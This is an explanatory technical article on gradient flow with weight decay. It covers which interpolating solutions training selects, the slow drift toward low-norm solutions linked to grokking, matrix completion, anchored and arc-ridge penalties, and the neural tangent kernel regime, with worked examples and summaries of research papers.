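# Gradient descent with weight decay in the limit of infinitesimal steps: which functions it learns and how simple they are

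## What are gradient flow and weight decay?

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. The network's weights are adjustable numbers, and a training loss measures how far its outputs are from the correct answers on a set of examples. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Weight decay is a common addition that also shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitesimal steps, where the weights move along a smooth curve described by a differential equation.

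Theorists study this limit mainly because they can often solve the equation, or at least work out where its solutions end. The end point matters because a large network can fit its training examples in many ways, which can give very different answers on new inputs.

To make this precise, collect all the weights in one vector θ. Once the architecture is fixed, every choice of θ gives a function f(θ; x) of the input x, so a network is a map from weights to functions. For n training examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the squared training loss is

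F(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(θ; xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

The loss depends on the function only through its values at the n training inputs, so fitting every example exactly imposes n equations on the weights. An overparametrised network has more weights than examples, so the solutions typically form a surface in weight space. This surface is called the zero-loss set, and each point on it is an interpolating solution. Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* that linear regression has infinitely many optimal solutions as soon as the inputs have more dimensions than the training data span.

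Litman and Guo (2026) open their analysis in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* by noting that overparametrised networks can fit labels that are pure noise, yet the same training procedure usually does well on real data. A perfect fit therefore explains little about how a network will behave on new inputs, because that behaviour depends on which interpolating solution training reaches.

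### The update rule and its continuous limit

With learning rate η (the size of one step) and weight decay λ (the strength of the pull towards zero), one step of gradient descent is

θ ← θ − η(∇F(θ) + λθ),

where ∇F is the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. The term λθ is the gradient of (λ/2)‖θ‖², half of λ times the sum of squared weights. Weight decay under plain gradient descent is thus the same as adding that penalty to the loss. The equivalence fails for some other optimisers: AdamW, for example, keeps the decay separate from its rescaled gradient.

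For the continuous limit, fix a time t, take k steps of size η = t/k and let k grow without bound. *Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression* (2025) takes this limit for penalised linear regression. The change in θ per unit of time tends to

dθ/dt = −∇F(θ) − λθ,

which is gradient flow with weight decay. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so 10,000 steps at η = 0.01 correspond to 100 units of time. Read in the other direction, gradient descent is the simplest numerical scheme for solving this equation, the Euler method.

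The step size η and the decay strength λ can both go to zero, with different effects. Letting η go to zero turns the sequence of steps into a curve and leaves λ unchanged. Letting λ go to zero weakens the pull on the weights, but very weak decay still differs from no decay, because a weak pull that acts for long enough moves the weights a long way. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that, under mild conditions, the flow with decay approaches the flow without it on any fixed stretch of time as λ shrinks. They also stress that running the flow to its end and then shrinking λ to zero may give a different point from shrinking λ first and then running the flow.

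### An example with two weights

The model f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, which has only two weights, illustrates this. With a single training example, x = (1, 1) and y = 1, the loss is F = ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)², and the zero-loss set is the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. Training starts at (θ₁, θ₂) = (2, 0), where the model's output on the training input is 2, which is 1 too high.

The equations become simple in terms of the sum s = θ₁ + θ₂ and the difference d = θ₁ − θ₂. The training example constrains s and has no bearing on d. Both weights have the same slope, s − 1, so the flow is

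ds/dt = −2(s − 1) − λs and dd/dt = −λd.

Without decay, the second equation is dd/dt = 0, so the difference stays at its initial value of 2. The sum falls to 1, and the flow stops at (1.5, −0.5), the zero-loss point nearest the start.

With decay the solutions are

s(t) = 2/(2 + λ) + (2 − 2/(2 + λ)) exp(−(2 + λ)t) and d(t) = 2 exp(−λt).

The sum approaches a value just under 1 at rate 2 + λ, and the difference shrinks to zero at rate λ. Both weights therefore approach 1/(2 + λ), which tends to 0.5 as λ goes to zero. The point (0.5, 0.5) is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights of all the points (0.5 + c, 0.5 − c) on the zero-loss line. That sum is 0.5 + 2c², which is 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5) and 2.5 at the end point without decay.

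The two rates are far apart when λ is small. At λ = 0.001, the error in the sum halves every 0.35 time units, while the difference halves every 693 time units (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by λ).

| Time | θ₁, also the prediction at (1, 0) | θ₂ | Prediction at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 1.566 | −0.432 | 1.135 |
| 10 | 1.490 | −0.490 | 1.000 |
| 693 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
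| 5,000 | 0.506 | 0.493 | 1.000 |
| no limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

By time 10 the model has fitted its only example, and the training loss barely changes after that. But the prediction at the new input (1, 0) then falls from 1.49 to 0.5 over thousands of time units. Without decay it would have stayed at 1.5. The functions learned with and without decay both fit the example perfectly, so the difference between their predictions comes entirely from the starting point and the decay.

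Using finite steps changes little in this example. Gradient descent multiplies the difference by (1 − ηλ) at each step. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) derives the same recursion for weight components that the training data do not span. After t/η steps, the difference has been multiplied by a factor close to exp(−λt). With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, it halves in about 6,930 steps. The learning rate has to stay below 2/(2 + λ), a little under 1. Above that, each step overshoots the zero-loss line by more than the previous error, and the weights diverge.

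### Linear regression in general

The same split occurs in any linear model with squared loss. The training inputs form the rows of a matrix X, and the labels form a vector y. The singular value decomposition of X gives perpendicular directions in weight space, each with a number σⱼ that measures how strongly the training inputs vary along it. Litman and Guo start from zero weights and solve the flow with decay separately along each direction. Along direction j, the weights settle at rate σⱼ²/n + λ and reach a fraction σⱼ²/(σⱼ² + nλ) of the value that would fit the data exactly. Any component perpendicular to all the training inputs receives no gradient from the loss and shrinks as exp(−λt). In the two-weight example, n = 1 and σ² = 2, so the rates are again 2 + λ and λ.

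The flow therefore ends at

θ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y,

where Xᵀ is the transpose of X and I the identity matrix. This is the ridge regression estimate, a method that *Accelerated Gradient Flow* (2022) credits to Hoerl and Kennard in 1970. Zero initial weights are not necessary for the result. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, show that gradient descent with any positive λ reaches the ridge estimate from every starting point, provided the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest σⱼ²/n plus λ.

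As λ goes to zero, the ridge estimate tends to X⁺y, the least-squares solution with the smallest norm, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. If the data can be fitted exactly, X⁺y is the smallest-norm solution that fits them. Zhao (2026) gives a short proof in *From Approximation to Emergence*. X⁺y is a linear combination of the training inputs, and any other interpolating solution differs from it by a vector z perpendicular to every training input, so by Pythagoras its squared norm is larger by ‖z‖².

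Without decay, the flow ends at X⁺y plus the part of the initial weights perpendicular to the training inputs. In the example, X⁺y is (0.5, 0.5) and the perpendicular part of (2, 0) is (1, −1), so the flow ends at (1.5, −0.5). If training starts from zero, there is no perpendicular part, and the flow reaches the minimum-norm solution even without decay. In general, the decay-free limit is the interpolant closest to the start. Litman and Guo call it the minimum-norm interpolant for a general starting point, which is correct only when the start has no perpendicular part. The agreement between decay and no decay from a zero start does not carry over to networks whose internal representations change during training. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) reports that weight decay in these networks selects systematically different interpolating solutions from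 the plain flow.

The formulas also show that a direction with σⱼ²/n equal to λ is only half fitted. For decay to leave the fit almost unchanged and act only on the free directions, λ must be well below the smallest non-zero σⱼ²/n, which can be very small because real data often hardly vary in some directions. Vanishing decay does not always give the best predictions. If the labels are noisy and the true coefficients have no preferred direction, the ridge estimate with the lowest expected error has a λ that grows with the noise and with the ratio of weights to examples, so it does not interpolate.

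Stopping the plain flow early has a similar effect to ridge regression. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) compares the two. In a direction with s = σⱼ²/n, ridge regression keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the full fit, and the flow stopped at time t keeps 1 − exp(−ts). Under the natural matching λ = 1/t, these fractions are 0.5 and 0.63 in a direction with s = λ. No choice of λ for a given t makes the two agree for all s. This comparison assumes that the flow starts at zero. From any other start the difference is larger, because stopping early doesn't change the free directions. In the two-weight example, d would still be 2.

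### Homogeneous networks

Beyond linear models, much of the theory assumes that the network is homogeneous. This means that multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed degree L:

f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x).

A linear model has degree 1. The main non-linear case is a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so scaling all the weights in a network without bias terms by c multiplies the network's output by c once for each layer of weights. A ReLU network with L layers of weights and no bias terms therefore has degree L. For example, doubling all the weights in a two-layer network quadruples its output.

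Differentiating the definition with respect to c at c = 1 gives Euler's relation: the inner product of θ with the gradient of f with respect to θ equals L·f. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) uses this relation to derive the decay of the function from the decay of the weights. The term −λθ in the flow changes the output at rate −Lλf. If the loss gradient were zero, the outputs of a three-layer network at λ = 0.001 would halve in 231 time units, a third of the time the weights would take to halve.

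Many practical architectures are not exactly homogeneous. For example, multiplying all the weights and biases of a two-layer network by c multiplies the output-layer bias by c but the rest of the output by c². *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2022) handles biases and residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, by letting different weights scale at different rates. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves that two standard image architectures, ResNet and DenseNet, are near-homogeneous if they lack batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations within each batch of examples). However, near-homogeneity helps most when the weights are large, and weight decay keeps them from becoming large.

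### What "simple" means here

Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, so it may not pick the simplest function that fits the data. In the two-weight example, the weights pass through (1, 0) around time 693, where the model is f(x) = x₁. This function fits the data and uses only one of the two inputs, so many people would call it simpler than the average of x₁ and x₂. The flow still continues to the average, because the sum of squared weights is 0.5 there and 1 at (1, 0).

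Changing the parametrisation changes which solution has the smallest norm. Zhao considers a linear model whose coefficients are the squares of the weights, cᵢ = θᵢ², so the sum of squared weights is the sum of the coefficients. Suppose fitting the data requires c₁ + 2c₂ = 1. If the weights are the coefficients themselves, the minimum-norm solution is (c₁, c₂) = (0.2, 0.4). In the squared model, it is (0, 0.5), so the model ignores the first input. Gradient flow on the squared model also approaches this solution without weight decay if it starts from very small equal weights and some regularity conditions hold.

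Depth itself affects which functions weight decay favours. A deep linear network multiplies several weight matrices together, and if its layers are wide enough, it can compute exactly the same linear maps as a single matrix. But *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) notes that minimum-norm deep linear networks are known to favour low-rank maps, whose outputs vary in only a few independent directions. A function's representation cost is the smallest sum of squared weights with which a given architecture can compute it. For a network trained with weight decay, a simple function is one with a low representation cost, so the same function can be simple for one architecture but not for another.

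## Where does training end when the weight decay is very small?

In a linear model, the zero-loss set is flat and the flow with decay has an exact solution, but a neural network's zero-loss set is usually curved and there is generally no formula for the path of the weights. Boursier and colleagues proved in 2025 that, as the decay becomes very small, training still follows the same pattern as in the two-weight example. The weights first fit the data almost as if there were no decay, then drift along the zero-loss set towards smaller norms.

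### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a general training loss F, so it doesn't require a particular architecture or a homogeneous network. It assumes that F has a continuous third derivative and that the flow without decay stays bounded. It also assumes a technical condition which guarantees that such a bounded flow converges to a single point. Functions built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms satisfy this condition.

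These conditions exclude two common cases. ReLU networks are not smooth, because a ReLU has a kink at zero. Classifiers that perfectly separate their training classes violate the boundedness condition, because the usual classification losses keep falling as the weights grow.

The theorem also places conditions on where the plain flow ends. In overparametrised models, the stationary points of F (where its gradient is zero) usually form continuous sets. The set containing the plain flow's end point must be a smooth manifold, meaning a surface without corners or self-crossings. It must consist of local minima, and the loss must rise at least quadratically in every direction that leaves it. The loss's matrix of second derivatives then has zero eigenvalues in directions along the manifold, and all its other eigenvalues stay above a fixed positive number. For a network that fits its training data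 exactly, this manifold is part of the zero-loss set.

### The fit and the drift

Early in training, the decay adds only a small push of size λ‖θ‖. Boursier and colleagues show that at time t the flow with decay differs from the plain flow by at most

λ t exp(ct) R,

where R bounds the size of the weights and c bounds how quickly the gradient of F changes from place to place. At any fixed time this gap vanishes as λ goes to zero. The exponential eventually makes the bound useless, but it remains good until a time of about ln(1/λ)/(2c). That time grows without limit as λ shrinks, so for small enough λ the weights come very close to the plain flow's end point before the decay has any visible effect.

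To follow what happens next, the proof measures time in units of 1/λ. With τ = λt, the flow becomes

dθ/dτ = −θ − (1/λ)∇F(θ).

The decay now has strength 1, and the loss gradient is multiplied by the very large number 1/λ. If the weights leave the manifold even slightly, the loss pushes them straight back. Only the part of the decay that runs along the manifold can still move them, and in the limit of small λ the motion is

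dθ/dτ = −P(θ)θ,

where P(θ) projects a vector onto the directions tangent to the manifold at θ. This is gradient flow on half the squared norm for a point that has to stay on the manifold. The weights thus take the direction along the manifold in which their norm falls fastest. At λ = 0.001, one unit of τ is 1,000 units of ordinary time.

This argument relies on the loss gradient having almost no component along the manifold. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025), a concurrent paper, derives the same drift and bounds this component. Near a zero-loss set without singular points, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and any tangent direction is at most a constant times the distance to the set. Musat illustrates this with the loss (θ₂ − θ₁²)², whose zero-loss set is a parabola. At a distance of 0.1 from the point (1, 1), the gradient is about 2 degrees from perpendicular, and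 at 0.01 it is about 0.2 degrees from perpendicular.

During the drift, the weights' distance from the manifold and the size of the loss gradient are both roughly proportional to λ. The gradient's component along the manifold is therefore of order λ², while the decay's component is of order λ. Musat also proves that weights that start on the zero-loss set stay near it forever if λ is small enough. The flow can only lower the sum of the loss and the decay penalty, so the loss can never exceed the initial penalty.

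Musat then tested the predicted direction in small two-layer ReLU networks trained on modular addition. At each step he compared the actual weight update with an estimate of the direction that lowers the norm fastest along the zero-loss set. The two were most similar while the test loss was falling. The networks used finite steps and a non-smooth activation, so this is some evidence that the drift also occurs when the proofs' assumptions don't hold.

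### Why the order of the limits matters

In the two-weight example, training to the end and then shrinking λ gives a different solution from shrinking λ first. The theorem explains why this happens in general. However small λ is, the drift becomes large once t reaches about 1/λ, and that time goes to infinity if λ goes to zero first.

There are also limits in between. If λ goes to zero while τ = λt stays fixed, the weights in the example end at

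(0.5 + exp(−τ), 0.5 − exp(−τ)).

The first weight is then 1.40 at τ = 0.1, 0.87 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 5, so a very small decay does not by itself determine which solution training reaches. For gradient descent, τ is the learning rate η times the decay λ times the number of steps. A run of 100,000 steps with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001 has τ = 1, and in this example 37% of the initial difference between the weights remains.

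This separation of time scales could explain grokking, the rise in test accuracy that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. If the solution reached by the fast fit predicts badly and the low-norm solutions predict well, the test error stays high until τ is of order 1 and then falls. With squared loss, gradient flow without weight decay stops once it has fitted the data, so Boursier and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. Other work has found it in classification without decay. Their theorem makes no assumption about how the data arise, so it implies nothing about test error.

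### Why the end point need not have the smallest norm

When training with decay λ comes to rest, the loss gradient and the decay cancel. For the squared loss this means

θ = (1/nλ) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(θ; xᵢ)) ∇f(θ; xᵢ),

where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. As λ goes to zero, the remaining errors yᵢ − f(θ; xᵢ) shrink in proportion to it, and their ratio to λ stays finite. In the limit, the network fits the data exactly, and its weight vector is a linear combination of the output gradients at the training examples. Geometrically, the weight vector is perpendicular to the zero-loss set, so a small step along the set does not change the norm to first order.

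These are the first-order conditions for minimising the norm over the zero-loss set, and a point that meets them is called a KKT point. In a linear model, the output gradients are the training inputs, and only the minimum-norm solution meets the conditions. A curved zero-loss set can have many KKT points, including local minima, saddle points and local maxima of the norm.

With very small decay, training can end at a zero-loss point that does not have the smallest norm. An example is the model f(x) = θ₁(1 + θ₂)x, fitted to the single data point x = 1, y = 1. Its zero-loss set is the curve θ₁(1 + θ₂) = 1, which has two separate branches. If training starts at (−1, −2), which already fits the data, very small decay moves the weights along their branch to about (−1.22, −1.82), where the squared norm is 4.80. The other branch contains the point (0.72, 0.38), with a squared norm of only 0.67,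 but to get there the weights would have to pass through a region of higher loss, and very weak decay cannot push them through. Both points give f(x) = x, so the predictions are the same here, but in a larger network different local minima can give different functions.

Boursier and colleagues prove that, as λ goes to zero, the end points of training can only accumulate at KKT points. If the drift converges to a strict local minimum, meaning a point with a smaller norm than every other nearby point on the manifold, they prove that the end points converge to that minimum. This condition is hard to meet because many models have continuous symmetries. For example, if a model multiplies two weight matrices U and Vᵀ, applying the same rotation to the columns of U and V changes neither their product nor their norms. Every minimum then belongs to a continuous family of minima with the same norm,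 so none of them is strict.

### Completing a low-rank matrix

Products of this kind are the main non-convex example in the paper. Matrix completion is the task of recovering a whole matrix from some of its entries. The model represents the unknown matrix as UVᵀ, and training fits U and V to the observed entries. Many matrices match those entries, and the drift selects among them by lowering ‖U‖² + ‖V‖², the sum of all squared weights.

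A known identity translates this into a property of the product. For any matrix M, if U and V have enough columns,

‖M‖∗ = min ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) over all U and V with UVᵀ = M.

The left side is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of M. For single numbers, the identity reduces to the fact that ½(u² + v²) is at least |uv|, with equality when u and v have the same size. For matrices, the factorisation with the smallest sum of squared weights likewise splits each singular value equally between U and V. A penalty of λ/2 on the squared weights therefore amounts to a penalty of λ on the nuclear norm of M.

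Low nuclear norm tends to go with low rank. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix with three observed entries equal to 1 and one missing entry z has a nuclear norm of about 2.24 at z = 0 and 3 at z = 2. The norm reaches its minimum of 2 at z = 1, the only value for which the matrix has rank 1.

For their experiment, Boursier and colleagues generated a random 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 and kept half of its entries. U and V each had 10 columns, so the model could represent matrices of rank up to 10. They drew the initial weights from a standard normal distribution and set λ = 0.001. They then ran gradient descent for 10 million steps with a learning rate of 0.01, which amounts to 100,000 units of time.

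The training loss fell to almost zero by about time 1. At that point the product UVᵀ still had large singular values beyond the three needed, and its error on the full matrix was high. From around time 100, all but three of the singular values began to shrink. By about time 10,000 the model had recovered the true matrix, and the training loss had stayed close to zero throughout. The change became visible somewhat before 1/λ = 1,000, as expected, because by time 100 the decay had already acted for about 0.1 units of τ.

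The theorem covers the start of this drift better than its end. Boursier and colleagues show that the stationary points form a manifold if U and V have more columns (40 for matrices of this size) and we exclude the points where the combined weight matrix is singular. Low-rank solutions are among the excluded points, and Boursier and colleagues describe convergence to such points as an open problem.

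Musat takes singular points less seriously, because he proves that for almost every dataset the zero-loss set of a smooth network has none. His result does not cover the example here, where the labels are about 200 entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3. Such a matrix has only 111 degrees of freedom, so these labels belong to the exceptional datasets that "almost every" leaves out. At the solution training found, small changes to the weights can vary the observed entries in at most 111 independent ways, whereas a regular point would allow about 200. The proof is therefore incomplete for data that have a simple structure to discover.

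### A ReLU network with ten training points

A second experiment used a network with a single number as input and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs. The target function was a sum of three ReLUs, and the training set had 10 points drawn uniformly between −2 and 2. The initial weights were large, with variance 4, and gradient descent ran for a million steps with λ = 0.001.

By time 1 the network had nearly fitted the 10 points, but it predicted poorly between them. The norm began to fall noticeably around time 1,000. By about time 100,000 the network had learned a function with few kinks, which still fitted the points and had a much lower test error. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks because they aren't smooth, so this result suggests that the smoothness assumption is stronger than necessary for this behaviour.

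Boursier and colleagues found a similar delay in a model where each coefficient is the product of two weights. The model had 61 candidate Fourier terms and was trained on 12 points, and the drift recovered a target that used only three of the terms.

All three experiments used targets that are simple as measured by the norm (a matrix of rank 3, three ReLUs or three Fourier terms). The experiments are good evidence that the drift leads to such functions, but no evidence that real tasks have such targets. The large random initial weights also made the first solution unlikely to predict well.

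### When the starting weights carry information

*Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* treats the same drift as a distortion of the end point that the flow reaches without weight decay. That end point depends on the initial weights, so it can preserve useful information in them. The paper examines which penalties still lead to that end point as their strength goes to zero.

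In the kernel regime, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model. Anchored decay, which pulls the weights towards their initial values θ₀, then selects the interpolating solution closest to θ₀, the same solution that gradient flow reaches without decay. Ordinary weight decay generally leads to a different solution, even in this regime. The paper's main negative result is that in networks that learn features, anchored decay also changes the solution, however small the decay strength λ is.

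All the weight settings that give the same outputs on the training inputs form a surface, which the paper calls an output fibre. The zero-loss set is one of these fibres. The loss pushes the weights perpendicular to the fibres. The paper also defines a flow manifold, a surface that contains the training path and whose points all lead to the same solution under plain flow.

If the output gradients stay constant during training, the flow manifold is a flat plane perpendicular to the fibres. The straight line from the start to the solution lies in this plane, so a pull along that line has no component along the zero-loss set. When a network learns features, its output gradients change and the flow manifold curves. The straight line no longer lies in the manifold, and a pull along it generally has a component along the zero-loss set. The loss does not oppose that component, so the weights drift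 along the set.

Anchored decay therefore leaves the plain-flow solution θ* in place only if the displacement θ* − θ₀ is a linear combination of the output gradients at θ*, which can be checked. For ordinary decay, θ* itself must be such a combination, which is the KKT condition again. The condition is necessary, but it is sufficient only if no other interpolating solution has a smaller penalty, as the model with two branches shows. The paper presents it as sufficient without this requirement.

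The paper illustrates this with the model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x, fitted to x = 1, y = 1. The plain flow keeps θ₁² − θ₂² constant, so from (2, 0) it ends at about (2.06, 0.49). From there, very small anchored decay moves the weights to about (2.11, 0.47), while very small ordinary decay moves them to (1, 1). All three endpoints give f(x) = x, so only the weights differ here. When the model has more inputs and the training examples don't fully determine the function, such moves can also change the predictions.

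### Geodesic ridge and arc ridge

To keep the plain-flow solution, the paper replaces straight-line distance with distance along the surfaces. The resulting penalty, geodesic ridge, is the sum of two squared distances. The first is the squared length of the shortest allowed path along the flow manifold, from the initial weights to the point on it that gives the same training outputs as the current weights. The second is the squared distance along the output fibre from that point to the current weights. If the surfaces are flat, the sum is ‖θ − θ₀‖² by Pythagoras' theorem, so geodesic ridge equals anchored decay.

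As λ goes to zero, geodesic ridge selects the plain-flow solution. This is largely by construction, because the fibre term is zero at that solution and at no other interpolating solution. The result therefore identifies a penalty consistent with gradient flow, but gives no independent reason to think the plain-flow solution predicts better.

Geodesic ridge takes too much computation for large networks, so the paper proposes replacing it with arc ridge, which penalises the squared length of the path training has taken. This path is at least as long as the shortest path along the flow manifold, and tracking its length requires storing only one running total.

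Arc ridge pulls the weights straight back along the direction in which the loss is moving them. It therefore slows the flow down without changing its path. Training stops when

2λs = ‖∇L‖,

where s is the length of the path so far and L is the sum of squared errors. So arc ridge under gradient flow is a form of early stopping. The paper suggests setting λ to the variance of the label noise divided by the number of training examples, which would remove the need for a separate validation set to decide when to stop.

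### The transfer-learning experiments

The paper compares ordinary decay, anchored decay and arc ridge on two tasks that start from pretrained networks. In the first, the image network ResNet18 learned to estimate people's ages from face photographs in the UTKFace collection. Training updated all the weights for 50 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128 images, with three runs per setting. The ages had added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 years.

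In the second task, the language model DistilBERT learned to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. The ratings were on a transformed scale, with added noise of standard deviation 0.1. Each setting had two runs, which lasted at least 20 epochs and continued while the validation loss kept improving. Both experiments used a base learning rate of 0.003, lowered to 0.0003 for faces and 0.0001 for reviews at the strongest regularisation. Training used early stopping with all three penalties.

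Under strong regularisation, test error rose sharply with ordinary and anchored decay but only mildly with arc ridge. Under weak regularisation, all three methods performed about equally well. The paper attributes the sharp rise to the loss of useful pretrained features.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate it. Strong decay of either kind also stops a network from fitting its data, and anchored decay does this by keeping the weights near values where the new output layer is still untrained. The theorem concerns very weak decay, where early stopping ended training before a slow drift could have much effect. A direct test would train pretrained networks with weak decay long after they fit the data and track the test error as the norm falls. With only two or three runs per setting, these experiments are at most an indication that strong decay is risky when fine-tuning.

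### What decides whether the drift helps

The two papers agree that very small decay moves the weights along the zero-loss set, away from the solution that gradient flow without decay selects. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* attributes grokking under weight decay to this drift and accepts that the drift can improve predictions. The papers disagree about which solution to treat as the better default, and the answer depends on what the initial weights contain.

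One of Musat's toy models illustrates the dependence. A linear model with two weights, starting at (−1, 1), learns addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. The fast fit moves the weights to about (0, 2), where the model fits the training example but computes 2x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂. The drift then moves them to about (1, 1), where the model adds any two numbers correctly. On test inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the expected squared error falls from 2 to 0.

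If the true rule were instead y = 2x₂, the training example and the path of the weights would be the same, but the expected test error would rise from 0 to 2 during the drift. The starting weights happened to lead the fast fit to the right rule, and the drift then moved the weights away from it. Large random starting weights will rarely lead to the right rule. Pretrained weights are more likely to lead to a good first solution if the earlier task resembles the new one, and weak decay then does less harm if training stops well before τ reaches 1.

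## When does the trained network make the same predictions as a kernel method?

In the kernel regime, where the weights hardly move, the formulas for linear regression also apply to a neural network, with the gradients of its output with respect to the weights in place of the inputs. The result is a kernel method, which predicts labels for new inputs from the training labels using only a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Ordinary weight decay complicates this because over time it moves the weights far from where they started.

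### The linearised network

Let θ₀ be the initial weights and f₀ the function they compute. For weights near θ₀,

f(θ; x) ≈ f₀(x) + φ(x)·(θ − θ₀), with φ(x) = ∇f(θ₀; x).

The vector φ(x) contains the rate at which the output at x changes with each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights but usually not in x. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, is the inner product of two such vectors:

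K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′).

If training moves the weights a small distance along φ(x′) to raise the output at x′, the output at x changes in proportion to K(x, x′).

With squared loss, gradient flow moves the weights of the linearised network only along the vectors φ(xᵢ) of the training examples. The total displacement is therefore a sum Σᵢ aᵢφ(xᵢ). Let K(X, X) be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs and K(x, X) the row of values between x and the training inputs. An exact fit requires K(X, X)a = y − f₀(X), so the trained network predicts

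f₀(x) + K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).

The inverse exists if the vectors φ(xᵢ) are linearly independent. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) derives this formula and the predictions at every earlier time.

The model with two weights, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, is linear in its weights, so φ(x) = x. The kernel is 2 between the training input (1, 1) and itself, and 1 between (1, 1) and the new input (1, 0). With starting weights (2, 0), the model outputs 2 on both inputs. The formula gives 2 + ½(1 − 2) = 1.5 at (1, 0), the same value that the flow without decay reached.

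The random initial function f₀ stays in the formula, and *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions* (2020) points out that it adds variance to the predictions. One remedy is to train the scaled difference between two copies of the network that start with the same weights. This difference is zero at the start and has the same kernel as a single copy.

### Adding weight decay

Papers on wide networks mostly use the summed loss ½ Σᵢ (f(θ; xᵢ) − yᵢ)² instead of the average. With that loss, the nλ in the earlier ridge formula becomes λ.

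Anchored decay adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖². When training comes to rest, each coefficient aᵢ equals the remaining error on example i divided by λ. Substituting this into the linearised network gives

f₀(x) + K(x, X)(K(X, X) + λI)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).

In *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, Hu, Li and Yu (2019) prove that gradient descent on the linearised network with a penalty on the weights converges to kernel ridge regression if the learning rate is small enough. They wanted to keep networks from fitting wrong labels, and in their tests on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, the penalty worked about as well as early stopping or better.

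Ordinary decay pulls towards zero weights, where the linearised network computes

b(x) = f₀(x) − φ(x)·θ₀.

The solution has the same form, but with b in place of f₀:

b(x) + K(x, X)(K(X, X) + λI)⁻¹(y − b(X)).

If θ₀ is zero, b equals f₀ and the two kinds of decay give the same predictions. Otherwise their predictions generally differ, even as λ goes to zero. In the two-weight example, b is zero everywhere, so the prediction at (1, 0) tends to ½ · 1 = 0.5 under ordinary decay and to 1.5 under anchored decay.

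The two formulas can give the same predictions even when θ₀ is not zero. In a homogeneous network of degree L, φ(x)·θ₀ = L f₀(x) by Euler's relation, so b is zero if the initial output is zero for every input. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* holds that ordinary decay biases the solution from any non-zero start. In this case the bias affects the linearised network's weights but not its predictions. The real network, however, may not stay close to its linearisation while the weights shrink.

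### When the linearisation is accurate

Under the standard kernel scaling, the initial weights are standard normal and each layer's output is divided by the square root of its width. The linearisation is then accurate if the network is wide enough, because small changes to its many weights add up to an appreciable change in the output. Lee and colleagues prove that if the learning rate is below a threshold, the path of a network of width m stays within a distance of order 1/√m of the linearised network's path.

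They also trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers for 131,072 steps on 128 MNIST images. The relative change in the first and last layers' weights fell like 1/√m as the width m grew. The change in the kernel fell faster, at close to 1/m.

Width matters here because of its effect on scale. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, show that almost any smooth model behaves like its linearisation if its output is multiplied by a large factor α and its initial output is close to zero. For squared loss, their criterion is

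‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² ≪ 1,

where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both derivatives by α, so the ratio falls like 1/α as long as the initial error stays bounded. In a homogeneous network of degree L, multiplying the initial weights by c has the same effect as α = c^L.

If the model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x starts at (θ₁, θ₂) = (c, 0) and is trained without weight decay until it fits x = 1, y = 1, the kernel at the training input grows from c² to √(c⁴ + 4). For c = 1 it more than doubles, from 1 to 2.24. For c = 10 it grows only from 100 to 100.02, so the linearisation is very accurate even though the model has only two weights.

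A wide network's kernel can still change during training if the output has the wrong scale. Chizat and colleagues show that for a network with one hidden layer of width m, dividing the output by √m leads to the kernel regime, while dividing it by m lets the features change at any width.

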